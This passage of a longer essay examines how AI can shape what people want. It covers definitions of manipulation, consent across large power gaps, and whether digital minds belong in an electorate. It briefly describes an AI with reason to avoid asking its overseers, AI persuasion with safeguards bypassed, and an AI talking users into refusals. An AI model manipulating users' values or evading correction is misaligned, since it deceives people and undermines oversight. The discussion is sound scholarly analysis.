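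What a person would have wanted is also not a neutral standard. If a friend was about to introduce the woman to jazz, an AI that kept her at home with classical music would be interfering. And if everybody else uses AI, their assistants would still influence her values, even without an assistant of her own.

Byrnes also considers a standard based on long reflection. An AI would be giving counsel if it moved someone towards the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time in good conditions, and manipulating them if it moved them away. He shares Carlsmith's doubt that reflection has a single result. He adds that a person might go mad given unlimited time, that only some people might arrive at true beliefs, and that nobody knows how to train an AI to care about something so abstract. The standard also depends only on the direction of influence, so a lie that moved someone towards the right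 conclusion would count as counsel.

An AI would seem safer if it were indifferent to what people ended up wanting, and gave them relevant information without choosing it to produce a particular want. Byrnes says this standard fits ordinary intuitions well, and it rules out an adviser picking six facts about the reservoir to win a resident over. But he rejects it for the work he thinks matters most, explaining new and difficult ideas. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and tries another approach, so she cannot be indifferent to what the pupil ends up believing. Since people's beliefs affect their desires, an AI that tries to change what they believe also influences what they want.

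That objection is much weaker for a music player than for a teacher, and researchers have worked out one way to build indifference. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies an AI that learns its values by asking people, and so has a motive to interfere with the answers. In his example, the AI considers it equally likely that baking cakes or causing deaths is good. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and can first ask its programmers which is right. If it predicts that they will say "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, each worth 0.5 to it, for a total of 1.5. So it avoids asking. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would want to ask.

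Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". The AI's actions must not change, on average, how likely it thinks each set of values is to be correct. The programmers' answer can still move the AI from 50 per cent confidence to certainty, but only if the AI could not predict the answer. If it already knows that the programmers will say "cake", it should value cake now. The rule must also hold given any particular fact, or the AI can still gain by avoiding statements such as "the harder option is the right one". Armstrong did not know how to build an AI that obeys the rule.

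He therefore offers a cruder design that cancels the gains from a change of values. At the moment of change, the AI loses the reward it expects under its new values and receives what it would have expected under the old ones. If the music player's values are the woman's tastes, two evenings of jazz would earn it 4 points, plus 40 for the eight classical evenings she would have enjoyed had her tastes not changed. The total is 44, compared with 50 for playing classical throughout, so the AI has no reason to convert her. If a friend converts her instead, the AI starts playing jazz without resistance, which avoids the lock-in.

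But indifference does not protect her tastes. If she had rated jazz 6 from the start, the AI would have played it and changed her tastes as a side effect. Armstrong points out that such an agent will also give up anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. It might sell her jazz records the day before she comes to love them. He also wants the agent to accept only approved changes, so its designers still have to decide which changes are legitimate.

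### Definitions of manipulation

Researchers who test today's systems need a definition of harmful manipulation they can apply now, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they disagree on how to separate it from legitimate influence. Their proposals give different results for the reservoir adviser.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. The resident reasons about everything she hears, so the adviser doesn't seem to have manipulated her, unless choosing which facts to tell her already counts as subverting honesty. The word "deliberately" also excludes the gradual, unintended drift in norms that worries Byrnes.

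*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thinking or feelings mainly to serve the system or its designer rather than the user's reflective interests. An evaluator must therefore know the user's own goals as well as detect influence. The definition covers an adviser paid by the dam's builders. But it is hard to apply once an adviser has influenced the user's goals, as in the ten evenings, because the evaluator must then choose between the old goals and the new ones.

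*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates two questions that the other definitions combine. Evaluators first decide whether influence is manipulation by checking whether it is hidden, exploits weaknesses and targets the individual. They then decide whether it is wrong by considering who benefits. The adviser's selection is hidden and targeted, so it probably counts as manipulation even if the reservoir would be good for her. This approach seems the most useful for research because people who disagree about the reservoir could still agree on whether the adviser concealed its method.

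A different kind of test applies to the conditions under which influence happens. In a comment on his post *Hacking humans* (2017), Armstrong observes that people judge methods of persuasion partly by how well they work. They accept a quiet twenty-minute talk, but consider it brainwashing to repeat a message for twenty days to someone deprived of sleep. An AI might achieve the effect of brainwashing through a quiet talk. He therefore proposes that if an AI could convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, those conditions do not restrain it enough, and the process is unlikely to favour true beliefs over false ones.

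Present systems do not have that power, but one experiment shows how researchers could look for a weaker form of it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk with 2,724 Americans about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of and argue for or against it. With its safeguards bypassed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. If someone leaves such a conversation convinced, that reflects which side the model argued and is little evidence of whether the theory is true.

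Armstrong says his test is sufficient but not necessary, so a setting can fail to track truth even if some beliefs can't be instilled there. The test can show that a setting is unreliable, but a belief formed there may still be true, since an all-powerful persuader might happen to be honest. Applying the test to wants takes an extra step, because there may be no truth about whether jazz is better than classical music. Researchers could still randomly assign listeners to assistants that promote jazz, marches or folk songs. If each group came to love whatever its assistant promoted, a listener's new taste would be poor evidence that the music suited her especially well.

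### A science of preference change

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call for a new field, "preference science", to study how AI changes what people want. They define a preference broadly, as any conscious or automatic mental process that makes someone like or dislike something. This includes habits and emotional reactions that a survey about policy would miss. They distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

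Their framework links preferences to what people do, what they are able to do, and the surroundings in which they choose. Preferences affect behaviour, but behaviour often comes first. A woman who hears jazz every evening may learn to follow an improvisation, find the music easier to enjoy, and then seek it out. Nobody has argued with her, so researchers who looked only for persuasion would miss the change. They would have to record her listening and her skill as well as her opinions.

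Franklin and colleagues also distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what preferences to have, from "preference-change preferences", which are about how to acquire them. Someone might want to like exercise but object to an app using subliminal messages to make them like it. They warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no new measurements.

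### Study designs and what each misses

The simplest way to use meta-preferences is to record them before people start using an AI. The woman might write that she would like to discover new music but does not want to lose her love of classical. After ten evenings of jazz, an assessor could compare her tastes with what she wrote and see that she had discovered new music but lost her love of classical. This comparison is more informative than the totals of 50 and 76, and the AI could not have influenced what she wrote.

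Her record would still have gaps, because people cannot anticipate every change and some will expect none. Earlier influences may also have shaped what people write, as with the wife who wishes she were more obedient. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them, so the questionnaire may create the wish it records. Treating the record as binding would also lock in her meta-preferences, which she may have good reasons to revise.

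A randomly assigned comparison group without the AI shows the AI's average effect, which can hide changes in opposite directions. If half the listeners come to rate jazz four points higher and the other half four points lower, the average stays the same even though every listener's rating has changed. Researchers can detect this by comparing how widely ratings vary in the two groups, but they cannot tell what any one listener would have wanted without the AI.

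People in the comparison group talk to users, work for them and watch what they watch. If AI changes the culture of a whole town, its non-users will change too, and comparing them with users will understate the AI's effect. Assigning whole towns to use the AI or go without it reduces this problem but requires many towns, because people in the same town tend to change together. Even with many towns, a difference between the two groups would show that the AI had an influence, but not that the influence was bad.

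A period without a technology can show whether a want depends on continuing to use it. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being, which suggests that some of their polarisation depended on using the site. But they also followed the news less, so losing access did more than remove a bad influence on their views.

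How long a want lasts is a poor guide to whether it is good. Someone who learned to love jazz by careful listening would probably still love it after a month without the AI, but someone conditioned by a cult might also keep the wants it instilled after a month away. A want that fades may have been healthy, such as an interest in football that someone loses after moving away from the friends they watched it with. In the first days without the AI, people's reactions may reflect little more than a broken habit. After years of use, people may lack the skills to live as they did before, so taking away the AI would not restore their earlier situation.

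Regret after a change in wants is fairly good evidence that the change was harmful. A lack of regret is weaker evidence that it was safe, because a person whose wants have changed completely no longer has the old wants that would make them regret it. *Constructive Alignment* has people evaluate the whole course of events at the end, so their answer depends on when the end comes. After one evening of jazz, the woman would probably wish she had heard classical music, and after ten she would be glad of the change. Regret can also be misleading when it is present. A man who took up climbing on an AI's suggestion and broke his leg may regret it only because he was unlucky.

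Together, these methods could narrow the dispute about the youth orchestra that the town's AI closed. Support for reopening it fell from 700 residents to 100 over ten years. A record from before the closure might show that most of the 700 had wanted their children to learn to play with others. If support stayed near 700 in similar towns that had lost an orchestra but did not use the AI, the AI would be a likely cause of the fall. The town could then bring the orchestra back for a season and ask residents again. If 600 now wanted to keep it, that would suggest they had forgotten something they valued. But a season of concerts also influences people, and residents who preferred music at home could fairly ask why answers given after the concerts should count for more than those given before.

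## Whether consent stays valid across a large gap in power

A town that cannot tell whether its residents' wants have changed for the better may try to avoid the question by asking for their consent. Medicine relies on consent in much the same way. When a Jehovah's Witness who can think clearly refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, her doctors must not give her one, even if she will die without it. They have to judge whether the refusal is really hers, not whether it is wise. The same test would be useful for AI, provided that a system far more capable than the person could not steer them into giving whichever answer served its goals.

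### Four conditions and how to meet them on paper

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as permission for someone to do something to a person under a particular description. For example, a man who lets a doctor touch him for a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. Consent is valid if the person giving it has the capacity to decide, has the relevant information, understands it and agrees voluntarily.

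All four conditions leave room for dispute. Some courts require doctors to disclose what doctors usually mention, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. Under a third standard, doctors must disclose what the particular patient would find relevant given her values. Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. People in drug trials often fail to grasp that they might receive a placebo, and they overestimate how much the trial will help them. Threats make consent involuntary, but a fear that nobody meant to cause may do so too. A patient whose own doctor invites him to join her study may worry that refusing would affect his care.

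In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish two senses of informed consent. One is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient knowingly and freely permits a procedure. The other is effective consent, which satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. A patient who signs a form without reading it may give effective consent without autonomous authorisation. Many doctors seem to think mainly of effective consent. The reference entry *Informed Consent* cites American polls in which most physicians took informed consent to mean a signed form or a disclosure.

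An AI could satisfy the rules for every condition and still leave the patient without a real decision.

| Condition | What the record shows | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The patient passed a test of clear thinking | The AI chose the hour at which she is most agreeable |
| Information | The AI told her every relevant fact | It chose the order that would lead her to agree |
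| Understanding | She answered every question correctly | The questions did not cover what she would have cared about most |
| Voluntariness | Nobody threatened her, and she could say no | She depends on the AI for everything else and did not want to disappoint it |

Doctors sometimes put the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis to make it sound better, and philosophers have discussed whether a patient's consent is still valid when they do. The doctor is guessing at the effect, whereas an AI could have tried thousands of arrangements on similar patients.

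Some philosophers set a lower standard for consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the patient does not understand everything the doctor ought to disclose. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that ignorance or false beliefs make a decision less autonomous. Ordinary people may also be lenient. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a talk abstract from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities, describes studies in which people counted consent as valid if the patient was capable of autonomous decisions, even if she did not make this one rationally or authentically. The speaker thinks this weakens doubts about the consent of people affected by nudges or biases.

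These views make it easier to treat consent as valid despite bad explanations or ordinary persuasion. They give less support to consent that an adviser has arranged, because when a patient is merely ignorant, nobody has chosen her mistake for her. A nudge changes only some people's choices, so people who tolerate nudges might still object to an adviser that could get either answer from almost anyone.

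### When the question decides the answer

In his 2024 essay *Consent across power differentials*, Ramana Kumar asks how anyone could respect the wishes of a person whose answers they can predict and shape. He assumes the stronger party means well, because he thinks a difficult problem would remain even without greed or malice.

Suppose a babysitter knows that a child says yes nine times in ten to "Shall we read the story in bed?" and once in ten to "Do you want to go to bed now?" Both questions are honest. She has to ask one of them or say nothing, which also has a predictable result. If she picks the question that will get the result she thinks is best for him, his answer is evidence of her opinion and hardly any evidence of his own.

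One commenter on *Consent across power differentials* suggests that stronger parties should blind themselves to information about weaker ones, much as parents can respect a child's privacy to resist the urge to meddle. A babysitter who did not know which question would get a yes would have to leave the answer up to the child. However, an AI that knew nothing about its user would explain things badly, because it could not tell what confused her. As a compromise, the AI could explain with full knowledge of the user, and someone else could then ask for her consent in words fixed beforehand. This would keep the AI from steering her through the final question, though its explanation still could.

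The comparison with children is useful partly because most people accept this kind of power over them, such as steering a toddler away from a hot stove without his consent. Another commenter extends this to AI, arguing that consent assumes each person is the best available judge of their own well-being, which is nearly always true between adults but would be false between a person and a superintelligence devoted to that person's interests. The commenter would want such an AI to let them choose when they could understand the options, and otherwise to keep them away from dangers too complex for them to judge.

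Kumar is wary of this because it is paternalistic. Medical ethics offers a stronger objection. Patients often know less than their doctors about what is good for their health, and some refuse a treatment that their doctors and families think is best for them, and that they themselves thought was best until they changed their minds. Doctors must still respect a capable adult's refusal. If consent protected only well-being, doctors could already override these refusals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other reasons for requiring consent, including non-domination, the idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control. That reason gets stronger as the gap in power grows, though it doesn't easily explain why doctors under close supervision must also ask for consent.

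Children also grow up, so parents can expect to explain their decisions one day to an adult as capable as they are. Until then, teachers, doctors and courts can overrule the parents. An adult will not grow into a superintelligence's equal, so an AI that treated adults as children would have no natural point at which to stop.

### Dialogue, recourse and a smaller gap

Kumar does not claim to have a solution, but he objects to treating consent as a single round of questions followed by an action. People need room to object later, change their minds and notice things they could not have foreseen. This recourse helps most when the adviser does not control whether the weaker party has second thoughts. Suppose a resident is free to leave an arrangement at any time and has a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing that it is bad for her. She then has a 71 per cent chance of noticing within two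 years. An adviser that could foresee those moments and reassure her in advance would bring that figure close to zero.

If wishes turn out not to be solid enough to respect, his best guess is that what matters is continuing dialogue in an inclusive community. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey, 2022) offers a reason to value dialogue for itself. Philosophers usually explain consent by the autonomy it protects, an approach Healey associates with opening a gate. If shared understanding also matters, an AI that correctly predicted someone's consent and acted without asking would miss part of the point of asking. But shared understanding is limited to what both parties can understand. A commenter observes that people who want to communicate with animals do better by learning the animals' signals than by teaching them human language, and a superintelligence would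 likewise have to make most of the effort to communicate with humans.

Kumar suspects the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power, though he doubts anyone could remove it completely. He lists several sources of power, including physical resources, support from others, intelligence, speed and private knowledge. A town could not make its AI less intelligent without losing the benefit of using it, but it could limit the AI's other sources of power. One commenter points out that a boss's power over an employee's career can affect their personal relationship. To prevent a similar problem, the town could forbid the AI that runs its budget from advising residents on whether to keep using the AI.

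Another commenter notes that power is rarely one-sided. Draft animals can injure their handlers, and oppressed people can revolt. Residents who can switch the AI off have some power over it, whatever it can predict. Under an unpublished proposal called "bounded empowerment", an AI would increase what people can do, either by changing the world or by telling them how to use the options they have. The commenter who describes the proposal helped develop it, but thinks it might still seem patronising in practice and suggests adding people's meta-preferences about how the AI should treat them.

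An agreement can also be valid and still be wrong to seek. Rees and Ichikawa, in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, agree that predatory relationships between professors and students, or employers and employees, are wrong, but deny that such relationships are always non-consensual. Saying that the weaker person could not consent gives her a bad choice between accepting that nobody wronged her and accepting that she was incapable of deciding. Similarly, lonely users of an AI companion who willingly give its maker their savings may be competent adults who knew what they were doing, and the company may still have exploited them.

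### Asking a model instead of the person

One commenter, replying to Kumar, sees the ability to predict people as the solution. The commenter would want a superintelligence to model them as accurately as it could and correct the model whenever they behaved unexpectedly. The superintelligence would then give the model as much power as it had itself and negotiate with it as an equal. It could not outwit the model, which would argue for what the real person wants.

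Giving a model that much power raises the problem of idealised preferences, because a vastly more capable version of someone may not want what that person wants. Another commenter doubts that even an ordinary model would always have definite preferences to copy, since what young children want is often indeterminate. But suppose the AI knows from a perfect model that the person would agree if asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and they disagree about whether it justifies anything.

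The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known objection to relying on hypothetical consent in *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that rational people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose he owns a painting and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, a court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

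People sometimes mention an imaginary agreement to make a different point. In another of Dworkin's examples, poker players discover mid-hand that the pack is a card short. One player expects to win and refuses to abandon the hand. The others may say that he would have agreed to abandon it if they had raised the possibility beforehand. Their real argument is that abandoning the hand is fair, and his imaginary agreement adds nothing to it.

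Dworkin allows an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. Having every reason to think the man would accept a transfusion helps to justify giving him one, even if he later changes his religion and condemns the transfusion. He loses nothing by not being consulted, because he would have said yes at the time. The exception does not cover an AI that uses a model of someone to predict their answer when that person is awake in the next room and could be asked.

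Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out a further objection. Suppose that a transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it, and that she would consent because she wants to live and cares about her family. Then the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons, and the doctor could appeal to them directly. Her hypothetical consent would be evidence that she has those reasons, but it would not itself justify the transfusion.

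Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters, because autonomy includes two values, and a person can have one without the other. She has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has non-alienation if what happens accords with her deep commitments, whoever decides. He argues that hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty. A perfect model of a resident might show that the AI budget fits everything she cares about. She would still not have decided on it, and if she actually refuses, the model's prediction that she would agree does not give the town her permission.

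The value of evidence about the resident's commitments also depends on where those commitments came from. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that preferences shaped by injustice have an autonomy deficit, which weakens consent based on them. An AI adviser's influence need not be unjust, but a model of the resident made after five years of advice would copy any commitments the adviser had instilled in her. The AI could then cite those commitments as her deepest wish.

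### Machines that predict or collect consent

Predicted consent is best suited to cases like Dworkin's exception. When a patient cannot decide, doctors usually ask relatives what she would have wanted. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, covering 16 studies, found that relatives predicted patients' choices correctly only 68 per cent of the time. Bioethicists including Rid and Wendler have proposed improving on this with data about similar patients, and others have suggested training a language model on the patient's own writing.

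High average accuracy would not be enough to justify using such a system. Suppose 98 out of 100 unconscious patients would accept a transfusion and two would refuse it for religious reasons. A program that always predicts acceptance is right 98 per cent of the time but wrong about both patients who would refuse. Relatives might be less accurate overall but know about a patient's religion. A sensible system would therefore have to report when it lacks evidence about an unusual patient, and someone would have to look for that evidence.

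The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a harder case, in which reliable algorithms or language models could predict that a patient who refuses a treatment would be glad to have had it. This differs from predicting her choice, because the treatment may cause the gladness. If an operation made every patient contented, the prediction would always be favourable. Even if the treatment left her values unchanged, she can answer for herself, so overriding her refusal would take away her sovereignty, just as relying on a perfect model would.

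AI could also conduct the conversation in which a patient gives consent, and some evidence suggests it could help. In a 2023 study, Decker and colleagues compared a chatbot's descriptions of the risks, benefits and alternatives for six common operations with surgeons' descriptions. The chatbot's were easier to read and scored higher for completeness and accuracy. The study compared only documents, so it did not show whether patients understood more or made choices that suited them better. A hospital that earns money from operations would also have a reason to prefer the chatbot that got the most patients to consent.

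Some people would rather not decide for themselves. A patient may ask her doctors to spare her the details and choose for her, and someone may tell an AI assistant to accept whatever terms it considers reasonable. Bioethicists usually dislike such unlimited permission, but are more willing to accept a waiver the patient can take back, such as "decide in my name unless I ask to resume control". Other rights may be impossible to waive. A person cannot sell herself into slavery, and perhaps cannot give up the right to leave a clinical trial. By the same reasoning, the residents could let an AI run their budget, but they should not be able to give up the power to take back control.

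### Minds designed to agree

The problem is clearest when one party creates the other's wants from the start. A digital mind (a possible mind that runs on a computer) might have interests of its own but also be designed to enjoy serving people. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that an AI that can give informed consent should not be made to work without it. The paper adds that such consent does not reliably protect the AI, especially if the consent was engineered.

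Bostrom and Shulman also worry about selection. Suppose an employer offers an unpleasant job to 1,000 digital minds and 999 refuse. The employer then makes 10,000 copies of the one that accepted. The whole workforce has consented, and no designer has altered anyone's wishes, but the lack of refusals shows only that the employer found one unusually compliant worker. They fear that demand for such workers could produce an enormous exploited underclass.

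Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. A company trains her by deceiving her, erasing her memories and changing her goals until she accepts her role. They consider whether her consent could justify this and find four difficulties. The training produces her consent, so it would have to begin before she could consent to it. She could not give informed consent while the training depended on deceiving her. The company would need strong evidence of her consent, as with donating a kidney to a stranger, because the training would severely harm her and mainly benefit others. And since training changes her drastically, her agreement at one stage does not show that she still agrees at the next.

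Some philosophers imagine avoiding the first difficulty by creating a mind with the right wishes from the start. In a thought experiment by Schwitzgebel and Garza, a conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe is created wanting to plunge into the sun to collect data. It knows how it was made, approves of it, and dies in ecstasy. Bradley and Saad reply that engineers could not build in Emma's values at the start, so they need the long training. Bradley and Saad also find Sun Probe's case doubtful, because its makers may have given it too little self-respect or no real opportunity to reconsider its values.

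Human children do not consent to their upbringing either, so the start-up problem cannot by itself make later consent worthless. Bostrom and Shulman accept that giving an AI specific motives is not generally wrong. They think designers should create minds that are likely to approve of having been created, but should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. Because the second requirement does not depend on the mind's own testimony, an observer can object to a suffering worker's situation without first proving that her consent is fake.

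The town's residents are much less malleable than Emma, but they can face the first and last of her difficulties. If their adviser shaped what they wanted before they voted to give it the budget, the vote cannot justify that influence. If it keeps shaping what they want, one vote cannot show that they would still agree on reflection five years later.

### How the law treats unequal parties

Pozen and Levinson observe that the spread of markets into more areas of life over the past half-century has made consent even more crucial. Courts have long been able to set aside agreements between parties who were too unequal, and they do not always require proof of a specific trick.

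English law lets a court cancel a gift or contract that resulted from undue influence. The court may presume such influence if one person placed trust and confidence in the other and the transaction calls for an explanation. The stronger party must then show that the weaker one acted freely. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood and gave it most of her property without independent advice. The Court of Appeal thought that she could originally have recovered what remained of the property, but most of the judges held that she had lost that right by waiting too long after leaving.

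Unconscionability depends on the terms of the bargain as well as the relationship between the parties. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), an American appeals court considered a shop's instalment contracts, which let the shop reclaim everything a customer had bought if she missed a payment on any item. The court said that a contract could be unenforceable if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other. Great inequality alone does not make a contract unenforceable, because hardly anyone could then make a binding contract with a large company.

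Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion can be the aim or the effect, but it must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour and cause such harm.

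Suppose a resident sells her farm to a dam company for a low price after her trusted AI adviser, which the company secretly pays for, shows her six well-chosen true facts about the reservoir. Under the rules on undue influence, her trust and the low price might be enough to require the company to justify the sale. Under Article 5, a regulator would have to show that choosing those facts was a manipulative or deceptive technique, that it impaired her decision, and that it caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. The secret payment would help to show deception, and the case would be much harder without it.

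The Act can stop a harmful system before thousands of people sell their farms, whereas a court hearing one seller's claim can cancel only her sale. But neither the Act nor the doctrine of undue influence deals well with a slow change in what people want. The doctrine concerns gifts and contracts, so it would not cover the resident's vote on the town's budget. Article 5 could in principle cover influence on a vote, but years of small, friendly suggestions may involve no deceptive technique and lead to no decision that obviously harmed anyone.

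### Safeguards that do not need a definition of manipulation

Some protections apply to every agreement of a certain kind, so nobody has to prove how the stronger party obtained consent. EU consumers who buy something online, for example, can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. A cooling-off period works if the influence wears off before the period ends. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40 per cent of a chatbot's effect on opinions remained a month later, so two weeks may be too short for a large decision. The AI adviser would also have to stay silent on the subject during that time, or it could renew the effect every day.

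Independent advice gives the weaker party a source of doubt that the stronger party does not control. In a 2001 ruling on wives who had guaranteed their husbands' business debts, the House of Lords said that banks should normally get confirmation that a solicitor had explained the risks to the wife without her husband present. The bank did not have to find out whether the husband had manipulated her. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that people dealing with highly persuasive AI might have to use a "guardian AI" as an intermediary. That would help only if the guardian had a different owner from the first system and did not share its biases.

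One proposal for digital minds is to let an earlier saved version examine a later change and veto it. People cannot save earlier versions of themselves, but a resident could give a friend who does not use the adviser the power to delay a major decision. The friend would probably notice if she had changed, but might also delay a change that was good for her.

A right to withdraw is the most general protection. People in medical research can leave at any point, even though they agreed to take part. Medical practice also treats consent and refusal differently. A patient who misunderstands an operation cannot validly agree to it, but doctors generally may not force it on her if she refuses because of the same misunderstanding. An AI could do the same by requiring good evidence of consent before it acts and accepting almost any request to stop, without needing to know whether the request was authentic.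 This approach has risks, since refusing can be fatal, and a system disposed to avoid a task could talk people into refusing it.

Withdrawing consent also has to remain practical. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making permanent choices early, particularly ones that could remove the will to reverse them. A town could lose the ability to reverse a choice as well as the will. After ten years of having the AI prepare its budgets, it might have no treasurer and nobody who understood the accounts. Dismissing the AI would then mean closing the library while the council learned to budget again. The councillors could avoid this by preparing every fifth budget themselves.

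## Who could count as "we": digital minds, copies and the limits of an electorate

The town can keep the power to take its budget back from the AI, but it also needs a rule about who may use that power. So far the voters have been its 1,000 adult residents. If digital minds came to live there, the town would have to decide whether to let them vote, and it could not hold a vote on that question without first deciding who could take part.

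### Why a vote cannot choose its own voters

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Miller (2020) points out in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that if a group asks a second group to draw up its list of voters, the second group needs a list of its own, and this could go on for ever. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that the problem reveals "one of the limits of the applicability of democracy". He hoped that admitting this limit would moderate claims that democracy is the only basis of legitimate government.

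Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, disputes Whelan's conclusion by separating democracy as a method from democracy as an ideal. The method needs a boundary before anyone can use it, but that boundary can still be wrong by the standard of the ideal. In his example, the American government holds a referendum on whether to test a nuclear weapon in Nevada, where fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where it would harm Mexicans. A large majority chooses the border. The count may be fair, but the Mexicans who would be harmed had no vote.

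The same thing could happen in the town. If only humans vote on whether digital minds may vote, the humans can keep them out, but if digital minds take part, they may be able to vote themselves in. Either result would confirm the electorate that produced it, so the town needs a reason other than the vote itself to prefer one electorate.

### Affected, governed or sharing a history

One answer is to include everyone whom a decision affects. Robert Goodin defended a broad version of this principle in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Who is affected depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes, so he includes everyone whom any possible decision would probably affect. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin accepts that this leads in principle to a single worldwide electorate voting on everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*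 argues that his broad reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries.

Miller objects that having a stake in a decision does not always give someone a right to help make it. Job applicants, for example, have a large stake in who gets the job. They are entitled to fair consideration by the selection committee, but not to a seat on it.

For digital minds, this answer depends on what counts as an interest. A law that switched off a chess program would frustrate the program's goal, but a virus has goals in the same thin sense. To avoid giving votes to viruses, a defender of the principle can count only the interests of beings that can feel or that have some sense of themselves. A digital mind that suffered whenever the town cut its electricity would then have a claim to vote, but whether it suffers cannot be determined from democratic theory.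 Arrhenius's reply to Whelan is therefore weaker here than in the case of the Mexicans, whose interests nobody doubts.

Another answer is to include everyone subject to the rules. Miller generally prefers it, because laws backed by force shape people's whole lives, and a vote gives them some protection against domination. But a digital mind could be "subject" to the law in several senses. If the law must recognise it as a legal person, the legislature can deny it a claim to vote by refusing that recognition. If the mind only has to be able to follow the law, a very capable AI might qualify even if it felt nothing. If it must also be able to judge whether the law is legitimate, it would need to be capable of moral reasoning. In the last two senses, a mind that suffers but cannot follow rules would have no claim, though it would have one if everyone affected were included.

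The remaining answer defines the electorate by shared history and institutions. Goodin rejects the version that accepts existing communities as they are. That version would imply that a country where one adult in a thousand can vote is no less democratic than one where every adult can, and campaigners for women's suffrage would have had no democratic argument.

Miller offers a better version, asking which group could live together as political equals, with enough solidarity to obey laws they voted against and to avoid policies that some members could not accept. It needs a fairly stable membership and overlapping interests, so that those who lose one vote can expect to win others. Theorists disagree about whether solidarity can grow out of cooperation alone or also needs a common identity, such as a shared culture. If cooperation is enough, digital minds that had worked beside the residents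 for twenty years might belong. Copying complicates this answer too, because a copy made last night would remember those twenty years as well as the original does.

### Mattering and deciding

Whether a being matters morally is a separate question from whether it should have a vote. Young children matter as much as anyone but cannot vote. Companies can own property and sue, though nobody thinks they feel pain.

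Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon and however they came to exist. But they add that equal status does not always require equal treatment. For example, if someone illegally made large numbers of copies, the law might limit the copies' political power so that nobody would gain by making them.

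A being that matters but cannot vote could have someone to speak for it. Goodin says that a guardian for someone who cannot represent their own interests needs to know those interests and be willing to act on them. Relatives are often suitable because they are close to the person. Digital minds might have no one like that, and the company that ran them would know them best but also have the most to gain from ignoring their interests. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the largest AI organisations should appoint someone now to represent the interests of digital minds, and give that person more independence over time.

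The distinction matters more if digital minds could have much stronger interests than people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". Some might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

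Some democratic theorists think that people's influence over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, says that this principle fits best with the idea of democracy as a way of adding up interests. If influence were proportional to stake, a single mind with 2,000 times a human's stake could outvote a small town. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind's strong claims with the combined claims of many minds. The distinction matters in practice because a limit on copying would not reduce the influence of one mind with enormous interests.

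Bostrom and Shulman suggest satisfying both sides by dividing resources rather than votes. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, someone who wanted to maximise total well-being would get nearly everything they wanted. Advanced AI might also create so much wealth that ordinary people would find the human share at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything. Humans would still need some way to protect their 0.01 per cent, so they would have a reason to care about votes even under a generous settlement.

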